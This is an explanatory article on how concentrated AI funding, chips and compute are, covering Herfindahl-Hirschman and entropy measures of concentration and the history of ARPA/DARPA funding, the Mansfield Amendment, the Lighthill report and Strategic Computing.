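# Concentration of frontier AI capability and dependence on a few funders and firms

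## What do concentration and dependence mean in AI research?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, concentration is the degree to which a few organisations supply most of the money, hold most of the computing capacity or build most of the leading models. A laboratory, company or country is dependent if it could not quickly replace a funder or supplier that withdrew. AI research has always relied on a few funders. In the United States these were at first military agencies, especially the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded as ARPA in 1958, and are now a handful of technology companies and their investors.

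Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Organisations that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Few organisations can train frontier models, and they depend on suppliers that are sometimes even fewer in number.

### What a frontier model requires

In July 2024 the heads of the competition authorities of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint warning about this market (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*). Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the officials listed four inputs: specialised chips, data at scale, specialist technical knowledge and substantial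 compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, study and run models. They did not list money, presumably because it can buy all four, though not always quickly, since a new data centre may have to wait for chips or electricity.

Chips have the longest supply chain. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a 2025 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, traces it back to the makers of factory equipment. Equipment makers build the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells one precise enough for the newest chips. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, run the factories that turn other companies' designs into chips. Chip designers, such as Nvidia, design and sell chips, usually without owning a factory. Memory makers, including SK Hynix,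 Samsung and Micron, supply the separate chips that store data and feed it to the processor.

Data-centre operators then install, power and cool the chips by the thousand. Cloud companies rent out this capacity by the hour or under long contracts. The largest owners of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) are called hyperscalers, while smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out compute only for AI. Developers use the capacity to train and run models. Application firms build products on these models, and users, from individual subscribers to governments, pay for the products. The money passes from users to developers, then to cloud companies, chip designers, foundries and finally ASML.

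One company can occupy several places on this route. Google designs its own AI chips, operates data centres, trains models and sells products that run on them. The industry as a whole still has many firms. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 companies in 32 economies that produce AI goods or services. Firms are scarce at particular points on the route, so a statement such as "AI is concentrated" means little unless the speaker says which point.

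### Funding, capability and dependence

Three separate claims about AI research are easily confused: that a few companies pay for it, that only a few companies can do it, and that everyone depends on those companies. Any one of them can be true while the others are false.

If one foundation supplied 70 percent of the money for research on a rare disease, funding would be concentrated. But the laboratories would not seriously depend on the foundation if three public agencies had budgets for the same projects and its share were large only because it answered applications sooner. If it closed, they would lose a few months to paperwork. Capability would also be widely spread if fifty universities had the staff and equipment to do the work.

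Large passenger jets are the opposite case, because capability is concentrated but funding is not. Two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, build nearly all of them, while hundreds of airlines and leasing firms supply the money.

Dependence can arise without either kind of concentration. Suppose twenty equally capable laboratories are in twenty different towns, and each is funded by a different local employer, with no other potential funder in town. No employer supplies more than a twentieth of the total funding, but each laboratory would close if its employer stopped funding it. A table of national funding would not show this dependence.

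Capability can also be concentrated while dependence stays modest. Few organisations can train a strong model, but some of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A company with the necessary hardware can keep using a downloaded model after the developer changes its prices or goes out of business, although it still needs somebody to train the next version. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* says that open models reduce reliance on a limited number of providers, but that open standards can also pull users into one firm's ecosystem.

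Dependence is a relation between two parties, and it comes in degrees. A rough measure is the share of a budget that comes from one source, minus the share the recipient could replace from elsewhere within, say, a year. A laboratory that gets 60 percent of its budget from one funder, but could replace five-sixths of that money, has 10 percent of its budget at risk. A laboratory that gets 25 percent from a funder nobody would replace has 25 percent at risk, so it is more dependent. The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Any foundry that makes advanced AI chips depends on ASML, however rich it is and however many customers it has.

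The answer can also differ between a business and its country. A business in a country without frontier developers may choose among several foreign ones without depending on any one of them. Its country may still depend on the one or two states where those developers are based. The 2026 OECD brief lists export controls, selective access and service disruptions among the risks for such a country. Switching from one American supplier to another does not protect against an American export rule.

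### How to measure concentration

Concentration is easier to quantify than dependence, and economists have measured it for about eighty years. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, defined it by how much of an industry's output comes from a few firms, and distinguished it from inequality. When one firm makes up the whole industry, concentration is at its maximum but there is no inequality, because there is no other firm to compare it with.

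The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. It ranges from near 0, when there are a great many small holders, to 10,000, when a single holder has everything.

Suppose three funders supply 60, 20 and 20 percent of a field's money. The squares of these shares are 3,600, 400 and 400, which add up to an HHI of 4,400. With five funders at 20 percent each, the HHI is five times 400, or 2,000.

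These figures mean little by themselves but are easier to interpret as an effective number of holders, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. This is the number of equal holders that would produce the same index. It is 5 for the five equal funders and 2.3 for the uneven three, so money in the uneven case is about as concentrated as if there were slightly more than two funders of the same size. *The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) traces the conversion to a 1969 paper by Adelman and also interprets the index as a probability. If two dollars are picked at random from the field's funding, the probability that both came from the same funder is the HHI divided by 10,000, or 0.44 in the uneven case.

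The index rises when there are fewer holders or when their shares are more uneven, and a formula in Rosenbluth separates the two effects. On the scale from 0 to 1, the index equals (1 + c²)/n, where n is the number of holders and c is the standard deviation of their shares divided by the mean share. Three equal funders would have an HHI of 3,333. For the uneven three, c² is 0.32, so the HHI is 32 percent higher, at 4,400. Most of the concentration in this example therefore comes from there being only three funders.

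Squaring gives the biggest holders a great deal of weight, which is a disputable choice. Ahern and colleagues prefer a measure that gives equal weight to the number of holders and the evenness of their shares. It takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each share written as a fraction. For the three funders with uneven shares, it gives 2.6 effective funders instead of 2.3, a small difference. The gap is much larger in a field with one funder at 50 percent and fifty more at 1 percent each, where the HHI method gives 3.9 effective funders and the entropy method about 14. In American employment data, the two methods show opposite trends. The number of effective firms in the average industry fell by 40 percent between 1990 and 2013 by the HHI method, but rose by 6.7 percent between 1990 and 2020 by the entropy method.

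The HHI gives extra weight to large holders, which is arguably useful for measuring dependence, because people fear the withdrawal of the 50 percent funder and fifty tiny funders would do little to soften that loss. But the index doesn't measure whether a funder could be replaced. The twenty laboratories with their twenty local patrons would have a very low HHI of 500, yet each could close if its patron withdrew.

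American competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers, and their threshold is a convenient yardstick. Under the current guidelines, from 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* gives the example of five equal firms, whose HHI of 2,000 is above the threshold, and six, whose HHI of 1,667 is below it. A merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed unlawful, although the companies may rebut the presumption. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023, so five equal firms did not count as a highly concentrated market between 2010 and 2023. Despite speculation that the second Trump administration would scrap the 2023 text, both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports.

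The authorities wrote these thresholds for companies that sell to customers. Nobody has shown that 1,800 marks a dangerous level of concentration in research grants or in compute that owners keep for their own use.

### Why the boundary of the market matters

The choice of which spending to count in the total can determine how concentrated funding appears. Suppose the three funders with shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent together spend $100 million a year on a speciality within computer science, and thirty others each spend $30 million a year on computer science in general. If researchers in the speciality could win that general funding for the same work, the relevant total is $1 billion. Although no funder's spending has changed, the largest funder's share drops from 60 percent to 6, the HHI falls from 4,400 to 314, and the effective number of funders rises from 2.3 to about 32.

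Which figure is right depends on whether the researchers really could get the other money. Competition lawyers test the corresponding question about products by imagining that a single firm controlled every product in a proposed market, and considering whether it could profitably raise its price by a small amount, often five percent. If too many customers would leave for something outside the market, the market is defined too narrowly. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition* acknowledges that the test has an inherent "fuzziness", and that a narrow market can be valid even when it lies inside a broader valid one.

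Real figures for the chip industry vary just as much with how the market is defined. By the estimates in the 2025 OECD paper, TSMC holds more than 60 percent of the world's contract chip manufacturing and 90 percent for the most advanced chips. For AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, TSMC's leadership has put its share at 99 percent. Squared, TSMC's share alone contributes more than 3,600 points to an HHI in the first market, 8,100 in the second and 9,801 in the third. Nvidia has over 80 percent of the graphics processors used for AI, but an estimated 54 percent of AI accelerators in China, where Huawei has 28 percent. A count of graphics processors also leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself, which outsiders have mostly been able to use only by renting them through Google's cloud.

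The HHI also depends on who counts as one holder. If the two 20 percent funders were foundations endowed by the same family, it would be fairer to count them as a single funder with 40 percent, which would raise the HHI by 800 points to 5,200. In general, combining two holders with shares of a and b percent adds 2ab points. AI has many part-ownerships and exclusive supply agreements between formally separate firms, so this problem comes up often.

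A share also describes only a single moment. The 2026 OECD brief argues that it matters more whether a market stays contestable, meaning that newcomers can still enter and customers can still switch easily. In its data, eight developers offered the best quality available at some price in early 2026, up from two about three years earlier, and a developer typically stayed in that group for only months. Such a market can have few leaders at any moment, none of them with much security. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) therefore proposes a dashboard that shows market power alongside separate indicators for entry, innovation, switching, access to strategic inputs and how often firms change rank.

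Switching becomes harder as people build on what they already have. Path dependence is the lasting effect of early choices on what is later cheap, normal or possible. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that people don't use a better alternative. CUDA, the software Nvidia built around its chips, is a likely source of both. It has become the industry standard, so a customer who switches to another company's chips may have to pay to rewrite its code as well as to buy the hardware.

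## How did one military agency come to fund most early AI research in the United States?

When AI research began in the United States in the mid-1950s, the government already paid for most work on computers. In 1950, federal agencies spent three times as much as industry on computing research and development (R&D), according to the National Research Council's history *Funding a Revolution* (1999). As late as 1963, government money covered 35 percent of computing R&D at IBM, 40 percent at Control Data and 50 percent at Burroughs, although Honeywell and RCA financed most of their own.

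Most of this public money was military. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh puts the military share of all federal R&D funding in the 1950s at about 80 percent. The armed forces were also the computer industry's best customers. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, a network that gathered radar data to direct American air defence, and earned more than $500 million from the project. In the 1950s IBM made more from custom military systems than from selling its standard computers.

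The military was several funders with separate budgets, so a project that lost one funder's support could turn to another. By 1949, Whirlwind, an MIT computer that began as part of a Navy flight simulator, was using nearly 65 percent of the mathematics research budget of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). ONR then planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. Whirlwind survived because the Air Force wanted it for what became SAGE and took over as the main sponsor. The National Research Council reports that the Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, against the Navy's $3.6 million.

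### The first sponsors of AI

AI started with private money. In September 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky, another young mathematician, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that researchers could describe precisely enough. The foundation's officers had doubts but granted $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The companies paid their own staff. The National Research Council thinks McCarthy would not have got the foundation's attention without Shannon.

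Shannon had already arranged for Bell Laboratories to employ McCarthy and Minsky in 1953. After the workshop, IBM welcomed McCarthy to its research laboratories, and Rochester helped develop LISP, which became a standard programming language for AI. But around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled, although some work on checkers and chess continued. Part of the reason was probably commercial. Haigh observes that AI produced no technology with clear commercial potential in its first few decades, which kept the range of sponsors narrow.

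Military offices paid for much of the rest. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND, the Air Force's think tank. The Air Force paid for almost all of it, including the computer. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) also funded most of Newell and Simon's later work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the most important of the early neural networks, in a university laboratory with Navy funding.

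At MIT, Minsky and McCarthy made a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they helped supervise six graduate students. In 1960, AI research had about half a dozen sponsors and very little money.

### How ARPA's computing office worked

ARPA moved into computing after losing most of its original projects. The Pentagon set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to run military space projects. Most of these soon went to NASA, the new civilian agency, so ARPA looked for fields that the Army, Navy and Air Force had not already claimed. One was command and control, the systems commanders use to receive information and give orders. President Kennedy wanted to improve these systems, and the Pentagon gave ARPA responsibility for the field in June 1961.

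*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) recounts that ARPA first commissioned a study of what computers could do for commanders. The study concluded that people commonly overrated computers, but it also recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which together come close to describing AI. In 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, created the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) and appointed the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it.

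Licklider wanted time-sharing, in which many people at separate terminals use one large computer at once. The 1961 study did not mention it, yet eight of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963 were working on it. Four of the nine also received money for AI: Newell's group at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT and a team at the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off. Licklider argued that AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" to command and control, but he avoided promising the military an automated command system soon.

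The office made decisions quickly because few people took part in them. A programme manager with an idea had to convince only the director of IPTO and the director of ARPA. Outside scientists did not review proposals as they did at the National Science Foundation (NSF). The manager could accept an unsolicited proposal, fund it several years ahead and leave the details to the laboratory. Robert Taylor, who took over the office in 1966, could not remember ever funding an individual's work. IPTO preferred large teams, which had fewer other sources of funding. Unlike NSF, it did not have to spread its money around the country.

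Programme managers were usually academics on two-year postings who knew the field and its people well. Each IPTO director could choose his successor. Haigh remarks that this might seem "a little too cozy by modern standards". Licklider had taught at MIT, and at ARPA he gave MIT a great deal of money. He later rejoined its faculty, ran an ARPA-funded project there and then returned to ARPA for a second term as director.

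That project was Project MAC, which began in 1963 to build a time-sharing system and received $25 million by 1970. The National Research Council puts its annual budget at $2.3 million, with about a third going to AI and few specific objectives attached. This means that Minsky's side of the project had roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant for Dartmouth. (The $2.3 million probably describes the early years, since $25 million over seven years works out at more.)

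Within two years of its founding, IPTO provided more money for computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. Its 1965 budget was $15 million. NSF's computing office had $12.8 million in 1967, but $11.3 million of that went to computing services at universities, mainly so that physicists, chemists and others could use computers.

A funder with more than half of the total adds at least 2,500 points to the HHI on its own, so federal support for computer science was highly concentrated even by the standard of today's American merger guidelines. That calculation leaves out industry, which was by then doing more of its own research. AI funding was even more concentrated. The historian Paul Edwards wrote that AI received as much as 80 percent of its annual funding from ARPA for over two decades, according to a passage reproduced in The Cache Flush's podcast episode *The Closed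 World* (2023). At 80 percent, ARPA alone would contribute 6,400 points, making the field's funding at least as concentrated as if it had come from 1.6 funders of equal size.

ARPA came to fund most early AI research because it was the only sponsor prepared to spend millions on a subject with no product in sight. It did not have to drive anyone out. IBM had decided against broad support, and NSF had no directorate for computer science. ONR helped ARPA by giving small contracts to promising researchers, whom ARPA could then fund on a larger scale.

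### What the money bought, and who went without

The main benefit was time, because multi-year contracts let graduate students count on support until they finished their doctorates and let laboratories plan beyond the next grant. For the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers saw their work as having essentially no immediate applications. Newell later wrote that nothing like the ARPA effort "had been in our wildest imaginings". Computer science was still small enough for a few well-funded laboratories to change it. American universities awarded only 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, who founded the three leading AI laboratories, were among the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

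ARPA's concentrated funding also benefited industry by helping to change a computer market that IBM dominated. MIT chose General Electric over IBM to supply the hardware for Project MAC's second system because IBM would not modify its machines. The project's early results persuaded IBM and other manufacturers that they would have to offer time-sharing too, and by 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell it to businesses.

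McCarthy believed the lack of outside review was an advantage. In a passage quoted by Boston Review (2024), he said AI would have grown much more slowly in the United States if its researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists, mathematicians, biologists and psychologists to give it substantial NSF money. He was probably right about the speed, because a new field with large ambitions and few results would have done badly before a panel of its competitors. But those committees might also have asked for evidence that ARPA never required, and McCarthy was among those who benefited most from not having to face them.

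The National Research Council describes a "two-tier system", with MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute at the top and nine other universities, including Illinois, Texas and Columbia, below them. Researchers elsewhere often had no funding competition to enter. ARPA's funding also did little to help the students it had supported continue their research at other universities after graduating, so many could not expect to make a career of it. A useful and probably unintended result was that these graduates took ARPA's methods and tools into civilian work more quickly than they might have otherwise.

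Access to computers was a further obstacle. NSF had noted in 1958 that university researchers outside defence work had little computing power, and by 1970 it had committed $66 million to campus computing centres. The centres helped many people use computers, but they did not replace long-term grants for AI research.

One official's preferences could delay even a funded group. Douglas Engelbart, who studied how people interact with computers at the Stanford Research Institute, asked IPTO for a local machine and an interactive workstation. Licklider told him to use a time-shared computer in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart recalled that the first year was "very unproductive", and Kita blames Licklider's direction for the delay. If there had been several funders of similar size, Engelbart could have taken his original proposal to another one.

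### Did military money shape the research?

Historians disagree about how much the military influenced the content of AI research as well as its budget. Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that the influence was deep, and that Cold War strategy affected both the design of computers and the "form and content" of major research programmes, including AI.

Edwards traces the idea of thinking as information processing to work on weapons systems that included human operators, and to the networks of scientists who did that work. In an air-defence system, radars, computers and operators had to exchange information within tight time limits. Designers needed to predict how each would perform, so they wanted a theory of human psychology that used the same terms as their theory of machines. A related piece, *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, links the American vision of a world under central control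 to AI's "microworlds", the small simulated settings in which programs operated. If this is right, ARPA had little need to instruct its researchers in the 1960s, because they already thought about intelligence in a way that suited command and control.

Haigh is more inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of an enormous military budget to their own obsessions. The military directly or indirectly supported most computing projects of the 1940s and 1950s, and AI received little compared with SAGE or missile guidance. The founders also did not behave much like servants of the Pentagon. McCarthy, raised as a communist, visited the Soviet Union five times during the 1960s. Minsky reportedly thought money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been more intellectually corrosive than Defense Department money. Philip Agre, who trained at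 MIT's AI laboratory and later became a critic of the field, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

This testimony is good evidence that ARPA rarely interfered. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews and computational analysis, likewise finds that until the late 1980s patrons treated AI as a basic science and left researchers to explore. The testimony is weaker evidence that the money had no influence. Minsky's remark compares a real funder with two imaginary ones, and Agre completed a doctorate only in 1988, so that recollection describes a later period. More importantly, grant recipients cannot easily tell which proposals researchers never wrote because ARPA seemed unlikely to be interested. The Boston Review essay makes a similar point by asking why researchers, if they were so independent, produced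 so few subversive or radical innovations.

Licklider's career partly supports both historians. In "The Truly SAGE System", a 1957 manuscript for an Air Force study, he described a network of "thinking centers" that would help scientists and engineers think. Kita shows that he took the basic design from SAGE, which supports Edwards's claim that military systems supplied some of the field's central ideas. But Licklider looks much more like one of Haigh's boondogglers in his later use of a command-and-control budget to fund time-sharing, which in its early form could not support the graphical displays that commanders needed.

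The chronology also counts against the strongest claim about ARPA, that it set the problems AI researchers worked on. The Dartmouth proposal set out the aim of simulating intelligence seven years before IPTO existed, and a private foundation paid for the workshop. In an interview quoted by Mirowski (2003) in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, Shaw described AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions, which could handle only well-specified problems. The military was a major patron of operations research, so it did influence AI, but through problems that researchers already knew and wanted to escape, without ARPA having to assign them.

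Edwards is therefore more convincing about where AI researchers got their picture of the mind, and Haigh about what they did with ARPA's money. In the 1960s, ARPA probably influenced the field most by choosing whom to fund. It selected a few groups, most of which favoured programs that manipulated symbols over neural networks, and gave them the means to train the next generation. The groups' freedom depended on the goodwill of a few officials and on Congress, which in November 1969 passed the Mansfield Amendment to restrict military spending on research without a direct military purpose.

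## What happened when the main funder changed its terms or withdrew?

The American armed forces were early backers of machine translation, the branch of AI that uses computers to translate between human languages. In 1966, three years before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published a damning review of the field's progress. The Defense Department, NSF and the CIA had sponsored this scientific panel, and American funding for machine translation dried up after its review, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM.

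Having three sponsors gave less protection than it might have, because all three had asked the same panel for advice and one unfavourable verdict could sway them all at once. Some related work continued. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's basic research around 1969 and described work on computer analysis of natural language that might be useful for translation. DARPA was funding translation research by 1991, when it gave a contract to the speech-recognition company Dragon Systems, according to the National Research Council. Recovery may therefore have taken as long as 25 years.

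### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

During the Vietnam War, many Americans thought the military had too much influence over universities. In response, Congress included Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment in *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barring the Defense Department from spending money on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule covered only funds authorised by that act, which were for the 1970 fiscal year.

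In October 1970 Congress adopted a weaker rule in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). A project now needed only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and the Secretary of Defense would decide whether it had one. But the new rule covered money from any act, so it did not lapse with the year's budget. Congress also declared that NSF should provide a larger share of the government's support for basic research.

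Historians give different dates for when Congress limited ARPA's funding to work with direct military relevance. The National Research Council uses 1969, while Haigh writes that Congress explicitly imposed the limit on ARPA in 1973 and links it to the agency's renaming as DARPA, which DARPA itself dates to 1972. The laws of 1969 and 1970 applied to the whole Defense Department, not just ARPA. So 1969 is the right date for the Mansfield Amendment, although AI researchers felt most of the pressure some years later.

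At first the amendment had little direct effect. The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, according to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. Only 220 of those involved money for 1970, a total of $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of what was available. The long-run loss was larger, because the services usually paid for projects in yearly instalments and would probably have continued many of them.

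The Pentagon gave its reviewers no common standard, and their decisions varied widely. The Navy's first reviewers disqualified five of 200 general physics projects, but the final review disqualified 47. The Navy also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

ARPA disqualified no projects under the amendment. GAO thought it had been too generous, and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural science, which seemed better suited to NSF. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, later recalled having to produce more paperwork and add more development work to the programme. In a passage quoted by Nilsson (2009), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, he did not remember having to drop a single project because of the amendment. In its submissions to Congress, the office emphasised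 what AI might do for the military and played down the theory.

Researchers learned to justify their work by its military uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a draft report from McCarthy's computer files, describes the scientific problem first and then potential military applications. The National Research Council concludes that ARPA funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

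### A director who wanted applications

The larger change came when George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, became DARPA's director in 1975. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), Congress had already repealed the original amendment, but the Defense Department had left its new policies in place. Heilmeier agreed with them. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West" and asked six questions of every proposal, including what would count as success and what the "mid-term" exams would be.

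A group of AI researchers told Heilmeier that his job as director was to get money to good people without asking questions, which was more or less how the office had worked in the 1960s. Heilmeier thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and sent back programmes that had no concrete milestones.

Basic research's share of the computing office's budget fell from about 60 percent at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent in the 1980 budget. If the total budget had stayed level, this shift alone would have cut basic research funding by 30 percent, and high inflation further reduced what the money could buy. Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat from 1975 to 1977, so overall growth did not offset the loss in those years.

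Speech recognition was one of the fields that lost DARPA funding. In 1971 Roberts had committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, with plans to continue for another five. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand how to test the systems, and they argued about the results. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives. DARPA ended it anyway and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

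The field continued during those eight years because IBM kept investing in it. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems. Robotics was more vulnerable to funding cuts. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where researchers had built a mobile robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, one of SRI's leading researchers, switched to writing software that gave geological advice.

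DARPA's computing budget recovered fairly quickly once its leadership changed. Robert Fossum, who succeeded Heilmeier in 1977, was less pessimistic about AI. Robert Kahn agreed to run the computing office in 1979 only if its budget would grow, and Roland reports that it had reached $82 million by 1982. A director could restrict the field's funding, or reverse a predecessor's restrictions, without persuading anyone else.

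### The Lighthill report in Britain

British AI researchers depended on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. By the early 1970s the council was worried that AI had not produced the results researchers had promised. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also asking for expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics but with no background in AI, to review the field. He spent 39 working days on the review and submitted it in 1972, and it was published in 1973.

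Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He approved of practical automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. The third part was a "bridge" between these two, consisting of general work on intelligent machines, which he identified with building robots. He found that this work had achieved very little, and he doubted that AI was a valid field of research.

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objected that this classification left no room for what McCarthy considered the main business of AI, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether a person or a machine does the solving. The objection was fair, because Lighthill had assumed that the middle category was worth funding only if it helped the other two. But McCarthy also conceded that the field had been "only moderately successful" so far, and he complained that AI researchers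 often made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked.

The review was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave it a "preliminary steer". Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, connects this to the council's concern about the cost of the computers. Haigh describes the commissioning of the review as an attempt to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

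Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he may have believed his conclusions despite the steer. A funder that wants a particular answer can choose a reviewer who is already likely to give it.

Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research quickly disappeared after the Lighthill report. Edinburgh suffered most, but its troubles had begun earlier. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who handled much of the department's administration, had left in 1970, and the remaining groups competed for computer time. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who used computers to study the mind, largely agreed with Lighthill and moved to Sussex in 1974. Eleven researchers from American institutions, including Nilsson, had written to the council's head in May 1973, but they had no say in its budget.

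Gregory's departure also shows why the damage was uneven. The Medical Research Council had paid for his new laboratory in Bristol, so a scientist who could present AI as brain research might have a second public funder. A group that wanted to build intelligent robots probably had no similar alternative.

In October 1982 Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had endorsed Lighthill's conclusions, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI again. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill, defending his own record, replied that his 1973 report had already helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because Michie had "moved to the sidelines". Britain soon began the Alvey project, a national computing programme that brought back generous public funding after a gap of about a decade.

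Lighthill's influence on the United States is harder to establish. The National Research Council reports that his review led the Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI. According to the council, the panel informed Heilmeier and contributed to the move away from robotics. But Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said of the review that "it didn't affect this country". The review may have helped Heilmeier make the case, but the politics of the Vietnam years and his own views would probably have been enough without it.

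### Was there a "first AI winter"?

Popular histories often combine these events into a "first AI winter", a collapse in money and confidence from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested this idea against the membership figures of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978.

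That is an average growth rate of about 23 percent a year during what should have been the worst of the winter, slightly faster than in the four years before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, so a general boom in computing does not explain the increase. Haigh also found that English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often during the decade. Nilsson's *Boomtimes* applies its title to 1975 through 1985, and credits the promise of applications with sustaining overall funding from government and industry.

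The leading laboratories could still have had a bad decade. Suppose three laboratories with 100 researchers each lose 20, while 60 other departments each hire two. The field gains 60 people, but researchers at the three laboratories see a fifth of their colleagues leave. Only a few institutions had ever received large ARPA contracts through informal agreements, so only they could lose them. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, and Haigh suspects that their experience became the field's collective memory.

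Membership is a weak measure of research, however, because a student or a curious programmer could join SIGART and receive its newsletter without doing any AI research. The figures do not show how many members had grants, how large the grants were, or whether the money paid for basic work. Membership might also rise when funding was tight, if people joined to look for jobs. Because SIGART was an American society, its records are also weak evidence about Edinburgh.

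"Winter" is a poor name for what happened to AI in the 1970s. Haigh's evidence rules out a general collapse of interest in the field, but it is compatible with a real loss of freedom at the institutions that had depended most on ARPA and with a severe contraction in Britain.

### Strategic Computing and the Lisp machine companies

Large-scale government funding returned in the 1980s. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation Project, a national programme to build more intelligent computers, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford led a campaign to persuade Americans that it threatened their economy. Feigenbaum was the best-known promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion over a planned ten years.

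The programme had three military showpieces: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system to help manage naval air battles. About 60 percent of the money was for industry. Of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI, more than 20 were established defence companies, so DARPA was no longer mainly funding exploratory research at a few universities.

The following figures, in millions of dollars, combine tables in the National Research Council's history and include Strategic Computing.

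| Year | Federal AI funding | From DARPA | DARPA's share | Basic research | Applied research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 77.6 | 73% | 44.1 | 61.5 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 112.1 | 71% | 63.1 | 94.0 |
| 1986 | 252.0 | 179.0 | 71% | 81.5 | 170.5 |
| 1987 | 257.0 | 179.5 | 70% | 85.5 | 171.5 |
| 1988 | 274.0 | 187.0 | 68% | 86.0 | 188.0 |

DARPA's share alone would contribute about 5,400 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of federal AI funding in 1984 and about 4,700 in 1988. Federal funding was still highly concentrated, though somewhat less than when ARPA may have supplied 80 percent of the field's money.

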